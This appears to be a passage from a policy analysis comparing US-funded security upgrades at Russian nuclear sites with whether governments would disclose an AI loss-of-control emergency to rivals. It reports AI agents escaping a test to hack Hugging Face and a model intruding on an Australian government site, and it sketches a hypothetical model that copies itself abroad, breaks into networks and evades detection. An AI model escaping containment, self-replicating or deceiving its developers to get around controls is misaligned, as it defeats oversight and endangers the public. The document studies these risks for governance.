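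The timing of the upgrades is another reason not to give American equipment most of the credit. According to Energy Department figures, by 2005 the program had improved security for only about half of Russia's weapons-usable material. As far as anyone knows, most of the other half stayed where it was through the worst years without American cameras or detectors. Staff loyalty probably explains much of that, and Russia may also have been lucky.

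### How well the security work lasted

Auditors could more easily check whether the programs had made theft harder. The Energy Department improved buildings in two stages. In the first 6 to 12 months, workers bricked up windows and fitted stronger doors and locks, and managers required two people to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. Over the next 18 to 24 months, workers added motion detectors, cameras, central alarm stations and computerized accounts of the material.

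GAO's *Security of Russia's Nuclear Material* (2001) concluded that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft, but that the department had no way to monitor whether they kept working. By the end of fiscal year 2006 the department reported 175 buildings in Russia and other countries as "secured", though work was still incomplete at 51 of them.

The department had less success in reducing the number of buildings that needed guarding. It had planned to help Russia remove all the HEU from 50 buildings and five sites by 2010, but GAO found that it had cleared only 25 buildings and one site. This was a significant failure because the buildings that still held HEU had to be guarded.

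American teams also rated 25 sites on seven aspects of upkeep, including training, maintenance and testing. GAO compared the ratings it had reported in 2010 with the latest ones, mostly from 2012 to 2014. The number of high ratings had risen by about half and the number of low ones had fallen by about half, though many sites still had low scores. The teams were judging places they had helped, so they may have been generous. But in their final reports they still raised concerns about how quickly guards would respond, how well sites tested their systems and whether there would be money to maintain them.

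In January 2015, Matthew Bunn wrote in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* that Russian nuclear security was "dramatically better" than in the 1990s. Outsiders have had little direct evidence since then. The nongovernmental specialists GAO interviewed for its 2020 report thought Russian sites had probably kept up their defenses against outside attackers but were not doing enough about theft by employees. One said tighter control by the security services might have reduced the immediate danger from insiders but might also make managers complacent about accounting for nuclear material. Relying on the security services at the expense of accounting would be a partial return to the Soviet method.

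### What the United States did with what it learned

There appears to be no publicly documented case of the United States using what its staff saw at a Russian nuclear site to gain a military advantage. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because an intelligence service would probably keep such a success secret, and GAO was checking how well the programs worked, not looking for spying.

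Hecker says the laboratories managed the dangers without compromising "either side's national security information", though he had reason to defend the work because he was one of its leading promoters. Lee reports that American security experts with access to Russian sites generally did not try to gather intelligence about past or current thefts. Lee's finding covers only thefts, however, and visitors can notice a lot without trying.

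The Americans learned where Russian security was weak. Their closing reports on the 25 sites described unfinished fences and other defects that would interest a thief or saboteur. GAO left the locations and types of security projects and the details of perceived threats out of its public report because the Energy Department considered them classified or sensitive. Information about weaknesses loses value with time. Energy Department officials said in 2020 that their reports, based mainly on observations from 2014 or earlier, probably no longer described the sites accurately.

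Washington did put pressure on Russia, but it did so through conditions on its aid, not by using what it had learned about Russia's nuclear security. The 1991 law required recipients to avoid excessive military modernization and to respect human rights, among other things. According to Budjeryn and colleagues, a Pentagon lawyer soon devised a way for the government to certify compliance, which the government used every year until Congress relaxed the rules under George W. Bush. Even so, the conditions halted new contracts for eight months in 2002.

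Russian site managers felt more pressure from the terms of the contracts. The National Academies found that Energy Department officials used their control of the money to insist on their approach and too often treated Russian experts as mere contractors. For years the department favored locks and sensors close to the material, while Russian regulations gave priority to protecting the whole site. Russian managers worried more about sabotage by Chechen militants than about theft, so they wanted stronger outer fences. The department later accepted that such fences could be essential at some sites.

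Russia also had to accept publicity about its weaknesses. In January 2001 a task force sponsored by the Energy Department called possible thefts from Russia "the most urgent unmet national security threat to the United States". GAO published repeated audits describing unprotected Russian material, because Congress wanted to know what it was paying for. Russian leaders probably disliked this. At an international summit in April 2010 their government declared that Russia had no vulnerable nuclear material, while the Americans were still trying to improve security at some Russian sites.

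Public evidence shows more clearly that Russia used the program against another participant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that in 2014 Russia illegally took over two Ukrainian laboratories that the program had upgraded. Russia has also accused Ukraine of running a secret biological weapons program with American support, deliberately misrepresenting joint work on laboratory safety. Accepting help can therefore harm a country even when the donor does not exploit what it learns.

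### Waste and freed money

A mid-1990s paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argued that Congress should stop funding the Pentagon's program. It said the program had accomplished very little, and that projects such as housing for former Soviet officers did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It also said American aid had freed money in the Russian military's budget for the war in Chechnya and new weapons.

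The charge that little had happened was fair at the time, because the Pentagon had been very slow to spend its money. Much of the work counted in the final totals came later. Cato itself published Lee's study in 2006. Lee criticized American strategy but accepted that nuclear security in Russia had improved and that American equipment had probably played some part.

The paper's two main complaints are also hard to reconcile. It observed that the program had not yet had the chance to waste much money, but a program that had spent so little could not have freed much money for Russia to spend in Chechnya.

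The argument about freed money is still worth taking seriously, because aid frees whatever money the recipient would otherwise have spent on the work. If Russia would have spent $60 million on a $100 million project, American funding for the whole project leaves it with $60 million for something else, while aid for a project Russia would not have funded at all frees no money.

By that test, the objection applies better to dismantlement than to security. Russia had promised to reduce its missiles, so it would presumably have found some of the money eventually. It seems to have intended much less to pay for security. A former director of a Russian nuclear facility, by then a prominent official, told the National Academies' committee that if his budget had grown, he would first have improved the bus service for his employees, and that protecting nuclear material would have come very low on his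 list.

The sums were also fairly small. Five billion dollars over about 20 years averages $250 million a year, and some of it paid American contractors or bought American equipment. That could have helped a desperate ministry in 1995 but would have mattered much less by the mid-2000s, when Lee reported a Russian budget surplus of $8.1 billion. Supporters also argued that the aid made Americans safer, and William Perry, defense secretary under President Clinton, called the program "defense by other means".

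### Whether aid rewarded neglect

The public evaluations contain no clear example of a Russian manager letting security decay to attract American money, and security was already poor in the early 1990s, before the aid arrived.

There is better evidence that Russian sites came to depend on the aid. The National Academies found that the sites had become used to American support and that managers had little incentive to spend more of their own money unless Russian inspectors found faults. In 2010 GAO reported that the Russian Defense Ministry had proposed replacing outdated equipment supplied through the American program at 11 missile force sites. Russia kept its nuclear security budgets secret, so the Americans could not tell how much it was contributing.

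But the remark about buses suggests that if the aid had ended, some managers would have left their buildings unprotected rather than buy alarms. Strict Russian inspections were probably a better remedy. A senior American official told the committee that no one invested in security until an inspector was coming who would catch them.

The Energy Department also planned to gradually reduce its support for upkeep while Russia increased its own. The National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006) recommended shifting the cost to the Russian government through a ten-year fund of about $500 million, with money from Russia and other members of the G-8 group of large economies.

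A firm deadline would have helped too, but it was hard to make one believable. Well before the original deadline of January 2013, officials estimated that they would need about $150 million a year after it. A theft after the funding stopped could have endangered Americans, so Russian managers had good reason to doubt that Washington would stop on time.

### The balance for each country

The security work could be worth its cost to the United States even if it prevented few thefts. Suppose a nuclear explosion in an American city would do $1 trillion of damage, an invented figure. The $2.2 billion spent by 2006 would be worthwhile if it lowered the overall chance of such an explosion by at least 0.22 percentage points, or about one in 450. Nobody can prove that it did, but a reduction of that size is quite plausible given how easily a thief could have reached the uranium in Building 116.

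Americans also gained knowledge they could use at home. In the 1990s, Bunn writes, Russian experts found a critical bug in the accounting software the United States had given them. The bug could make nuclear material disappear from the records, and both countries benefited from its discovery.

Russia probably valued the security work less than the United States did. When the National Academies' committee visited in 2003, well-informed Russians put other dangers first, such as chemical weapons, old submarines and material for "dirty bombs", which spread radioactivity without a nuclear explosion. They seemed less worried that someone would steal material for a nuclear bomb and set one off in a city. As in the earlier worked example, the United States had to offer something extra, which included contracts and help with dismantlement.

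Russia probably gained more than it lost from disclosure in the 1990s, when it was short of money and the danger of theft was high. The harm that can be documented was mostly to its pride and its control over its own sites. By 2012, Russia needed American money less, and its leaders could reasonably have thought they were giving up more than they gained, even if no American had ever misused what Russia revealed.

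## How losing control of AI compares with poorly guarded nuclear material

A developer has lost control of an AI system when the system acts in ways its operators cannot direct, contain or stop. A letter from a House of Commons (2026) committee to the British government describes a case from July 2026, in which several AI agents at the American company OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. A government that discovered a much worse case in its own country would have to decide what to tell its rivals.

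A state that discloses a problem controlling AI could be admitting that its laboratories would struggle to contain a dangerous system, which is like having a bad fence around nuclear material, or that a system has already got out, which is like having a canister of the material go missing. Russia mostly let the Americans see bad fences, so its experience is a better guide to admitting poor containment than to admitting an escape.

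### Objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, along with the objections to them. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear work from early on. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond, and governments do not agree about its dangers the way they did about the atomic bomb's after Hiroshima.

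Hatz still thinks the analogy is useful, because most of its uses do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

That defense is reasonable, but it doesn't help a government deciding whether to disclose a loss of control. The differences matter a great deal for that decision because each affects a condition that made disclosure worthwhile for Russia. Hatz also repeats a warning from two of the reviewed authors, Zaidi and Dafoe, about learning from a single case, which applies here because Russia is one case and Kazakhstan is only a partial second.

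### Whom a failure would hurt

The United States paid for locks at Russian nuclear sites because a stolen bomb might have gone off in an American city. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper about superintelligence, similarly treats loss of control as a danger to both the developer and its rival. It contrasts this with nuclear weapons. That contrast fits an arsenal, which its owner aims at others, much better than it fits poorly guarded uranium, which also endangered Russia.

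In that paper's model, a government that races instead of pausing accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the actual risk were close to that, a rival would badly want to know about a loss of control.

Most failures would be smaller. The July incident began in one company's test and harmed another company. A system that misbehaved inside a sealed laboratory might only delay its owner's work, and a rival could welcome the delay. An owner may also not know how far a system has spread when it has to decide whether to disclose a failure.

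A contained AI failure can matter to a rival that trains similar systems by similar methods, because its own systems may have the same fault. This was rarely true of nuclear security. The Americans could learn nothing about fences in Tennessee from a hole in a Moscow fence. The bug in the American accounting software was an exception.

An escape would also be harder to reverse than a theft. Czech police could recover the uranium they found in Prague because it was in one parked car. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can make more copies. Hatz notes that even researchers who compare AI chips to uranium see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights.

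The rival must also believe the danger is real. American and Russian scientists agreed on what a bomb's worth of uranium could do. A government that thinks people exaggerate the risk of losing control of AI will place little value on a warning about it, however sincere.

### What a rival could do about it

The Americans already had the equipment to secure Building 116, but there is no such standard repair for a misbehaving AI model. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the field has "no robust means to steer and control" the superintelligent systems it is on track to produce. Their view is pessimistic. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards catastrophe as the default outcome and favors an international halt. But an optimist would also struggle to name equipment that one government could ship to another to fix the problem.

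A warned rival can act mainly to protect itself, by repairing its software, disconnecting important networks and looking for intrusions. These measures are more like the radiation detectors at Russian border crossings than the locks on a vault, and they mostly benefit the rival.

If the escaped system is using computers on the rival's territory, the rival can help the owner directly by switching them off. The owner can't do this itself, so it is as helpless as Schelling's government that cannot collect taxes. If the system is running elsewhere, the owner already has strong reasons to stop it, and the rival can expect it to try without being paid.

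A warning may not be enough even for self-protection. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models how companies should release AI systems, considers what happens when attackers and defenders both use AI to find software flaws. Disclosing a flaw used to give defenders time. In the paper's account, that advantage disappears, and the defender has a head start only while it has the newest model and the attacker is a generation behind.

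The paper is about human attackers. If its reasoning also applies to a runaway AI system, a country with much weaker AI might not be able to do much with a warning. A close competitor would be best able to act on one, but it is also the country the system's owner would least want to tell.

### What an admission would give away

News of a bad lock in Russia revealed little about Russian warheads, but news of an AI system's escape could reveal that the system is very capable, since a weak one would probably not have got far. It might also show that the project has stalled while engineers look for the fault, which gives competitors a chance to catch up. Details of the escape could point to flaws that an attacker might use.

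A dispute in late 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate safety information from information about capability. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, another leading American developer. Anthropic gave METR data on training methods and computing power, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model, and let it interview staff, according to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

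METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, describing this as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

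Readers had some reason to want the full evidence, because METR and Anthropic disagreed on some points. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models of July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognized the case for not publishing the material but said Anthropic could still show it to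 the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11.

Anthropic had not lost control of a system, and the people asking were legislators in a friendly country. A rival government would presumably get less information. The case is still instructive because the data METR needed to judge the danger was much the same as the data a competitor would want in order to catch up.

Coe and Vaynman's problem of secrets kept in the same place is worse for AI than it was at Russia's warhead plants. The locks and the warhead parts were separate objects, so a careful host could in principle show visitors the locks without the parts. It is much harder to show how fast a company's research is moving without revealing something about the research.

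The company may also have redacted more than it needed to, and outsiders cannot check. METR saw the redacted material but could not publish an argument that relied on it.

Spies may already have exposed some of what an admission would reveal. Hatz cites Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its tight security. Ord expects key ideas about powerful AI to leak in the same way. Russia seems to have judged each American visit by how much it added to what outsiders already knew, and a government that suspects its rival has informants in its laboratories could judge an admission the same way.

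### Models of disclosure in a race

Long before the current AI race, economists studied why competitors reveal their progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several motives from earlier work. A firm may want to signal its strength and commitment, persuade cautious competitors to give up, or establish that an idea is already known so that nobody else can patent it. These are all reasons to advertise a success, whereas a laboratory reporting a dangerous system is disclosing a problem. Its report may still reveal a success that it did not want to advertise.

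*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model of an AI race that Armstrong and colleagues built in 2016. Each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Cutting safety improves its chance of winning but encourages the others to cut theirs. The researchers worked out the best strategies for competitors who know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In the last case, the winner's choice of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, so news that changes beliefs about the lead can change how careful the competitors are.

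A newer model more closely resembles a state admitting a weakness to a rival. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Haotian Ding (2026), not the Ding who wrote about nuclear locks, imagines a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves. The warning proves only that the danger exists, but because advanced laboratories make such discoveries more often, a rival that hears it may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its own research.

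Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of the laboratories with such a finding are advanced. The rival gains by speeding up only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that the laboratory it faces is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 6 and a less advanced one loses 2. Either kind of laboratory gains 7 from publishing a warning but loses between 0 and 20 preparing the evidence, with every amount in that range equally likely.

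If the rival always sped up after a warning, an advanced laboratory would publish only when its preparation cost was below 1, and a less advanced one when its cost was below 5. Only 23 percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so speeding up would be a mistake. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often, so 60 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and not speeding up would be a mistake.

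In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. Advanced laboratories, which have the most to lose, publish 20 percent of their findings, while the others publish 30 percent. Exactly half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories, so the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

Suppose a government rewards warnings, raising their value to a laboratory from 7 to 10.5. Laboratories publish 36 percent of their dangerous findings instead of 24 percent, but the rival now speeds up after three quarters of the warnings. The chance that a dangerous finding leads to a faster race rises from 12 to 27 percent. Half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so an official who studied only the published warnings would not notice the change.

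Haotian Ding also considers a laboratory whose only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. It warns only when that protection is worth more to it than the competitive loss, so its warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident even though the rival sometimes speeds up. An outside reward can undo this result, because a laboratory may then publish for the money even when a faster race adds more danger than the defenders remove.

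In Russia, payment made disclosure possible, and American knowledge of weak nuclear security did not make anyone build bombs faster. Paying for warnings about AI, however, could make the danger worse by prompting a rival to speed up its AI development. Adding a confidential channel is more promising, since in the model it sharply reduces how often the rival speeds up after a public warning.

The laboratory in this model still controls its system. A rival that heard of an actual escape might slow down instead, for fear that its own system would also escape. The model partly accounts for this, because a confirmed danger makes the rival less willing to speed up. The rival speeds up only if the news of progress outweighs the danger.

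Real warnings also tend to reveal more than those in the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and published summaries of its test scores with the warning. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Haotian Ding says it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But in a separate case, OpenAI said it started work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

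### A lead is a weaker backstop than a deterrent

Russian officials could show Americans a bad fence without weakening the missiles that protected their country. But a country leading in AI may believe its safety depends on keeping its lead. Barnett and Scher think AI progress could upset the balance of power, for example by giving one country a decisive military advantage. A government that expects this will feel threatened by any admission that helps a rival catch up.

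That fear is probably exaggerated for a nuclear power. Such a state would keep its deterrent if its AI project stalled, and unless AI made the deterrent useless, losing the lead would mainly reduce its income and influence. But leaders do not always distinguish between falling behind and being in danger. A private company has no deterrent and could lose its customers.

Barnett and Scher also describe a possible future in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They worry that this would be stable only if governments could see into rival projects. Security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the systems but weak enough to let other governments look in and interfere. A rival would then probably find out about a serious failure anyway, so the owner would gain less from hiding it. But admitting the failure might give the rival a reason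 to attack the owner's data centers. Russia's deterrent made such an attack unthinkable as a response to a poorly fenced nuclear site.

A big enough lead might partly serve as a deterrent. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarizes a study by Stafford and Trager, who found that a leader has a reason to share some technology with a competitor that agrees to leave the race, provided the competitor is not too close behind. The paper also reports a finding that publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk, except in a very intense race that a competitor can almost certainly win by cutting corners on safety. In Haotian Ding's model, news of a leader's progress would discourage its rival if the lead were insurmountable.

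These are theoretical results from models with different assumptions, but in all of them openness is hardest when the race is close. Developers are also most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so that may be when they are most likely to have a failure to report.

### Hours instead of years

Plutonium in a badly locked store stays there until somebody takes it. The two governments could spend almost two years negotiating over Elektrostal and still be able to secure the material there. An escaped AI system might leave them only hours or days to act, although nobody has enough experience of such escapes to know.

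So little time would rule out the gradual steps and long acquaintance that made disclosure tolerable for Russia. A government whose AI system had escaped would have to trust its rival immediately, without time to build a relationship first.

The rival would have no time to inspect anything either. It might suspect a trick, since a state that had launched a cyberattack could claim its AI had escaped. Slantchev's work on feigned weakness suggests taking that suspicion seriously. The rival could still check its own networks with little disruption after a doubtful warning, but it would want better evidence before disconnecting its banks or power stations.

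The news would also have to pass through more people than it did in Russia. The first people to notice would probably work for a company, and they would have to persuade their managers. The company would then have to tell its government, which would have to tell the rival. In the House of Commons letter, the British minister for AI was asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one in July, and whether they were adequate.

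The owner of an AI model has less to lose by disclosing its details, which may be out of date within months, while a warhead design can stay secret and useful for decades. The owner also loses less by describing a fault if it repairs the fault quickly.

Most of these difficulties apply when an AI has already escaped. A government that admits its containment is poor before anything has gone wrong has much more time, and can proceed in small steps as Russia did.

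### The worked example with an AI system

A rival can do less to help the owner of an escaped AI system than to help the owner of the vault in the earlier example. Suppose disclosure reduces the owner's losses by only 1 and the rival's by 12, after subtracting what the rival spends on defending itself, and exploitation again adds 9 to the owner's losses. The table compares this case with the vault and with some variations. All the numbers are invented.

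| Case | Gain to owner before exploitation | Net gain to rival | Exploitation cost to owner | Combined gain | Payment that leaves both better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly guarded vault | 6 | 7 | 9 | 4 | Between 3 and 7 |
| Escaped system; rival can only protect itself | 1 | 12 | 9 | 4 | Between 8 and 12 |
| Same, but the warning comes late | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | None |
| Failure confined to one laboratory | 0 | 0 | 9 | −9 | None |
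| Escaped system; rival can also switch off machines it is using | 10 | 12 | 9 | 13 | None needed |

The combined gain is 4 in both the vault case and the escaped-system case. But the owner of the escaped system needs a payment of more than 8, because the owner receives so little of the benefit. A delay that reduces the rival's benefit by a third eliminates the whole combined gain, so the two sides have no time to haggle.

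In the last row, the owner gains 1 by admitting the escape even if the rival pays nothing. The owner's gain could be large if the rival would otherwise mistake the system's intrusions for a deliberate attack. A government is therefore more likely to admit an escape when the system has already reached the rival's computers.

In the second row, the owner needs something to make up the shortfall of 8. Negotiating a cash payment during an emergency would be odd, and the laboratories' experience in Haotian Ding's model is a reason to be careful with rewards. The rival could instead promise to give a similar warning when one of its own systems escapes. That warning would be worth 12 to the owner, so the promise would be enough only if the owner saw a more than two-thirds chance of someday needing the warning and getting it.

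That may be too much to expect. Suppose two states agree to warn each other, and each is equally likely to have the next emergency. A state loses 8 by giving a warning and gains 12 by receiving one, so each gains an average of 2 per emergency. But a state having an emergency can avoid losing 8 by keeping quiet. If silence would end the agreement, it will give a warning only if it expects more than four further emergencies. States that expect few escapes, or fear the first could be the last, have less reason to keep the promise.

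The agreement also benefits the leader less than the follower. If the leader runs most of the advanced systems, it will probably have most of the emergencies. At these values, the leader loses from the agreement if it expects to have more than 60 percent of them, so the follower would have to offer something more for the leader to agree.

### Where rivals could work together

A government could reduce these problems by cooperating with its rival before an emergency, provided the cooperation itself revealed little sensitive information. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined whether joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

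| Area | Example | Main concern | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about a data center's hardware and security | Less challenging |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may bend the standards to suit themselves | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A joint computing center for safety research | A partner may misuse it or tamper with it | More challenging |
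| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could carry out cyberattacks | Methods that bring out a model's full ability may help the rival improve its own | More challenging |

Verification does well partly because the two sides can limit it to claims they already know about. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The instrument meant to show only a green or red light for Russian plutonium was based on the same idea. A rival could still hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool to fake compliance later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

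Hatz's review is more doubtful about verification. Many of the works it covers stress how hard it is to monitor software that changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. In one of them, Baker argues that verification could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already done successfully, if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Chips, unlike software, are physical objects, but they don't emit radiation that detectors could pick up, as uranium does.

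Bucknall and colleagues judged the areas by their risks and did not try to measure the benefits. Riskier areas may also offer larger benefits. Protocols are safe to share largely because they record what both sides already know, so a rival may learn very little from them. The projects that most improved Russian security, such as the work inside Building 116, would have looked risky on a similar list.

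Personal contacts like those that helped in Russia already exist to some extent between American and Chinese researchers, who write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. But the people who met at the test sites in 1988 were the weapons designers. Academic co-authors may not know the people in a company or ministry who would have to decide whether to report an escaped system.

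Of the protocols, common standards for reporting incidents would be the most useful in an emergency. Governments could write them without revealing anything about a particular model. They would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to require a report, and who should receive which facts.

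## What a state could tell a rival during an AI emergency

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but by early December 2026 they had apparently published no rules for doing so. On September 20, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). By September 26, when President Xi Jinping had finished a state visit to Washington, both governments had announced a channel.

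### The agreement of September 2026

The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
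| Topic | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the name, but the Chinese ministry kept the usual term. The ministry also announced that the two militaries would soon conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Either arrangement might apply if an AI system broke into a military network.

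Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Bessent's first proposal covered threats to national security, the September announcements left that condition out, and by November he was speaking of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) found it equally unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them. Neither topic had appeared in China's public summary.

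He described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly report a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That would cover an escaped system whose owner is known, but it might not cover an attack by an AI that neither government recognizes. EconoTimes reported that, as of November 17, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do after receiving a warning.

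Staffing has affected US-China AI talks before. American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, led by the White House's National Security Council and the State Department on one side and the Chinese Foreign Ministry on the other. The dialogue collapsed after the change of government in Washington, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to who staffed it. The two countries then went more than two years without official AI talks (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

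Trade negotiators now handle most AI issues between the United States and China, according to a Reuters report cited by researchers at Fudan University. They meet often, which could make the channel more durable. But they are used to trading concessions, and a trade official who receives a technical warning at night may not know what to do with it. The government being warned also has to answer, and Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

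It is not clear whether the dialogue met in November as planned, but Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

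The main announced result was an agreement between the presidents, as Bessent described it, that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no progress on the incident channel. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by November 28 how even the military understanding would work. There appears to be no public record that the dialogue met separately or that anyone opened the channel. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

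### Hearing about it from the developer

A government can't report an escape it hasn't heard about, and the developer will usually know first. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics, during what the company described as an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the US government would have wanted to explain the intrusion before China drew its own conclusions.

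Some American state laws set deadlines for AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

To see how much can happen in that time, suppose an escaped model doubles its number of copies every 12 hours, an invented rate. One copy would become 4 after 24 hours and 64 after 72. Fifteen days of doubling would produce about a billion, although the model would run out of suitable computers long before then.

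A company might also decide that it had nothing to report. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that secretly copied itself abroad might fit the deception provision, but the company's lawyers might not settle that question until 64 copies were running.

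These laws also send reports to state officials, while the federal government runs the channel to Beijing. California's officials may forward the reports, but SB 53 does not require them to. A company is free to call Washington the same day, and a responsible one probably would. But a government that has promised its rival quick warnings would be relying on the company's goodwill. It would do better to require companies to make a first call within an hour or two, even if they are still unsure of the facts.

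### Copies on a rival's computers

Suppose a company does call quickly. Its engineers have found that a model has copied itself to rented servers abroad. They know of 40 machines in six countries, 12 of them in a rival state, and suspect there are more. Some of the copies have started breaking into other networks.

The company's government could give its rival a warning without details, signs for recognizing the AI system, a request for a specific action, or technical access. It could stop at any of these levels of disclosure, as Russia could with its nuclear sites, and it could send more than one message at once.

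### A bare warning

The shortest useful message would be that an AI system is running outside its operators' control, that some copies may be in the rival's country, and that no government ordered what they are doing. Its main use would be to stop the rival from mistaking the AI's intrusions for an attack, though it would not help anyone find the copies. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that powers that deeply mistrust each other could easily take AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

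The warning reveals that a developer has lost control of a model capable enough to spread. Few companies train such models, so the rival could probably guess which company it was.

The rival can hardly check a bare warning and might take it for an attacker's alibi. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival has already noticed the intrusions and thinks there is an even chance that they are deliberate. It expects an honest government to send a bare warning 80 percent of the time and an attacker to send one 40 percent of the time. After the warning, it should lower the chance of an attack from one in two to one in three, which would still not reassure many generals.

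A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the rival has noticed anything, because an attacker who sent one would give up the advantage of surprise, which an honest government does not need. The government in this example therefore has a reason to call before it fully understands what has happened.

### Signs for recognizing the system

The government could also share the network addresses of the known machines, the accounts that rented them, the size of the model's files and the software flaws the model has been exploiting. The rival could then look for copies itself, including any the company has missed. A clever model might change how it operates, so some of these signs could be out of date by the next day.

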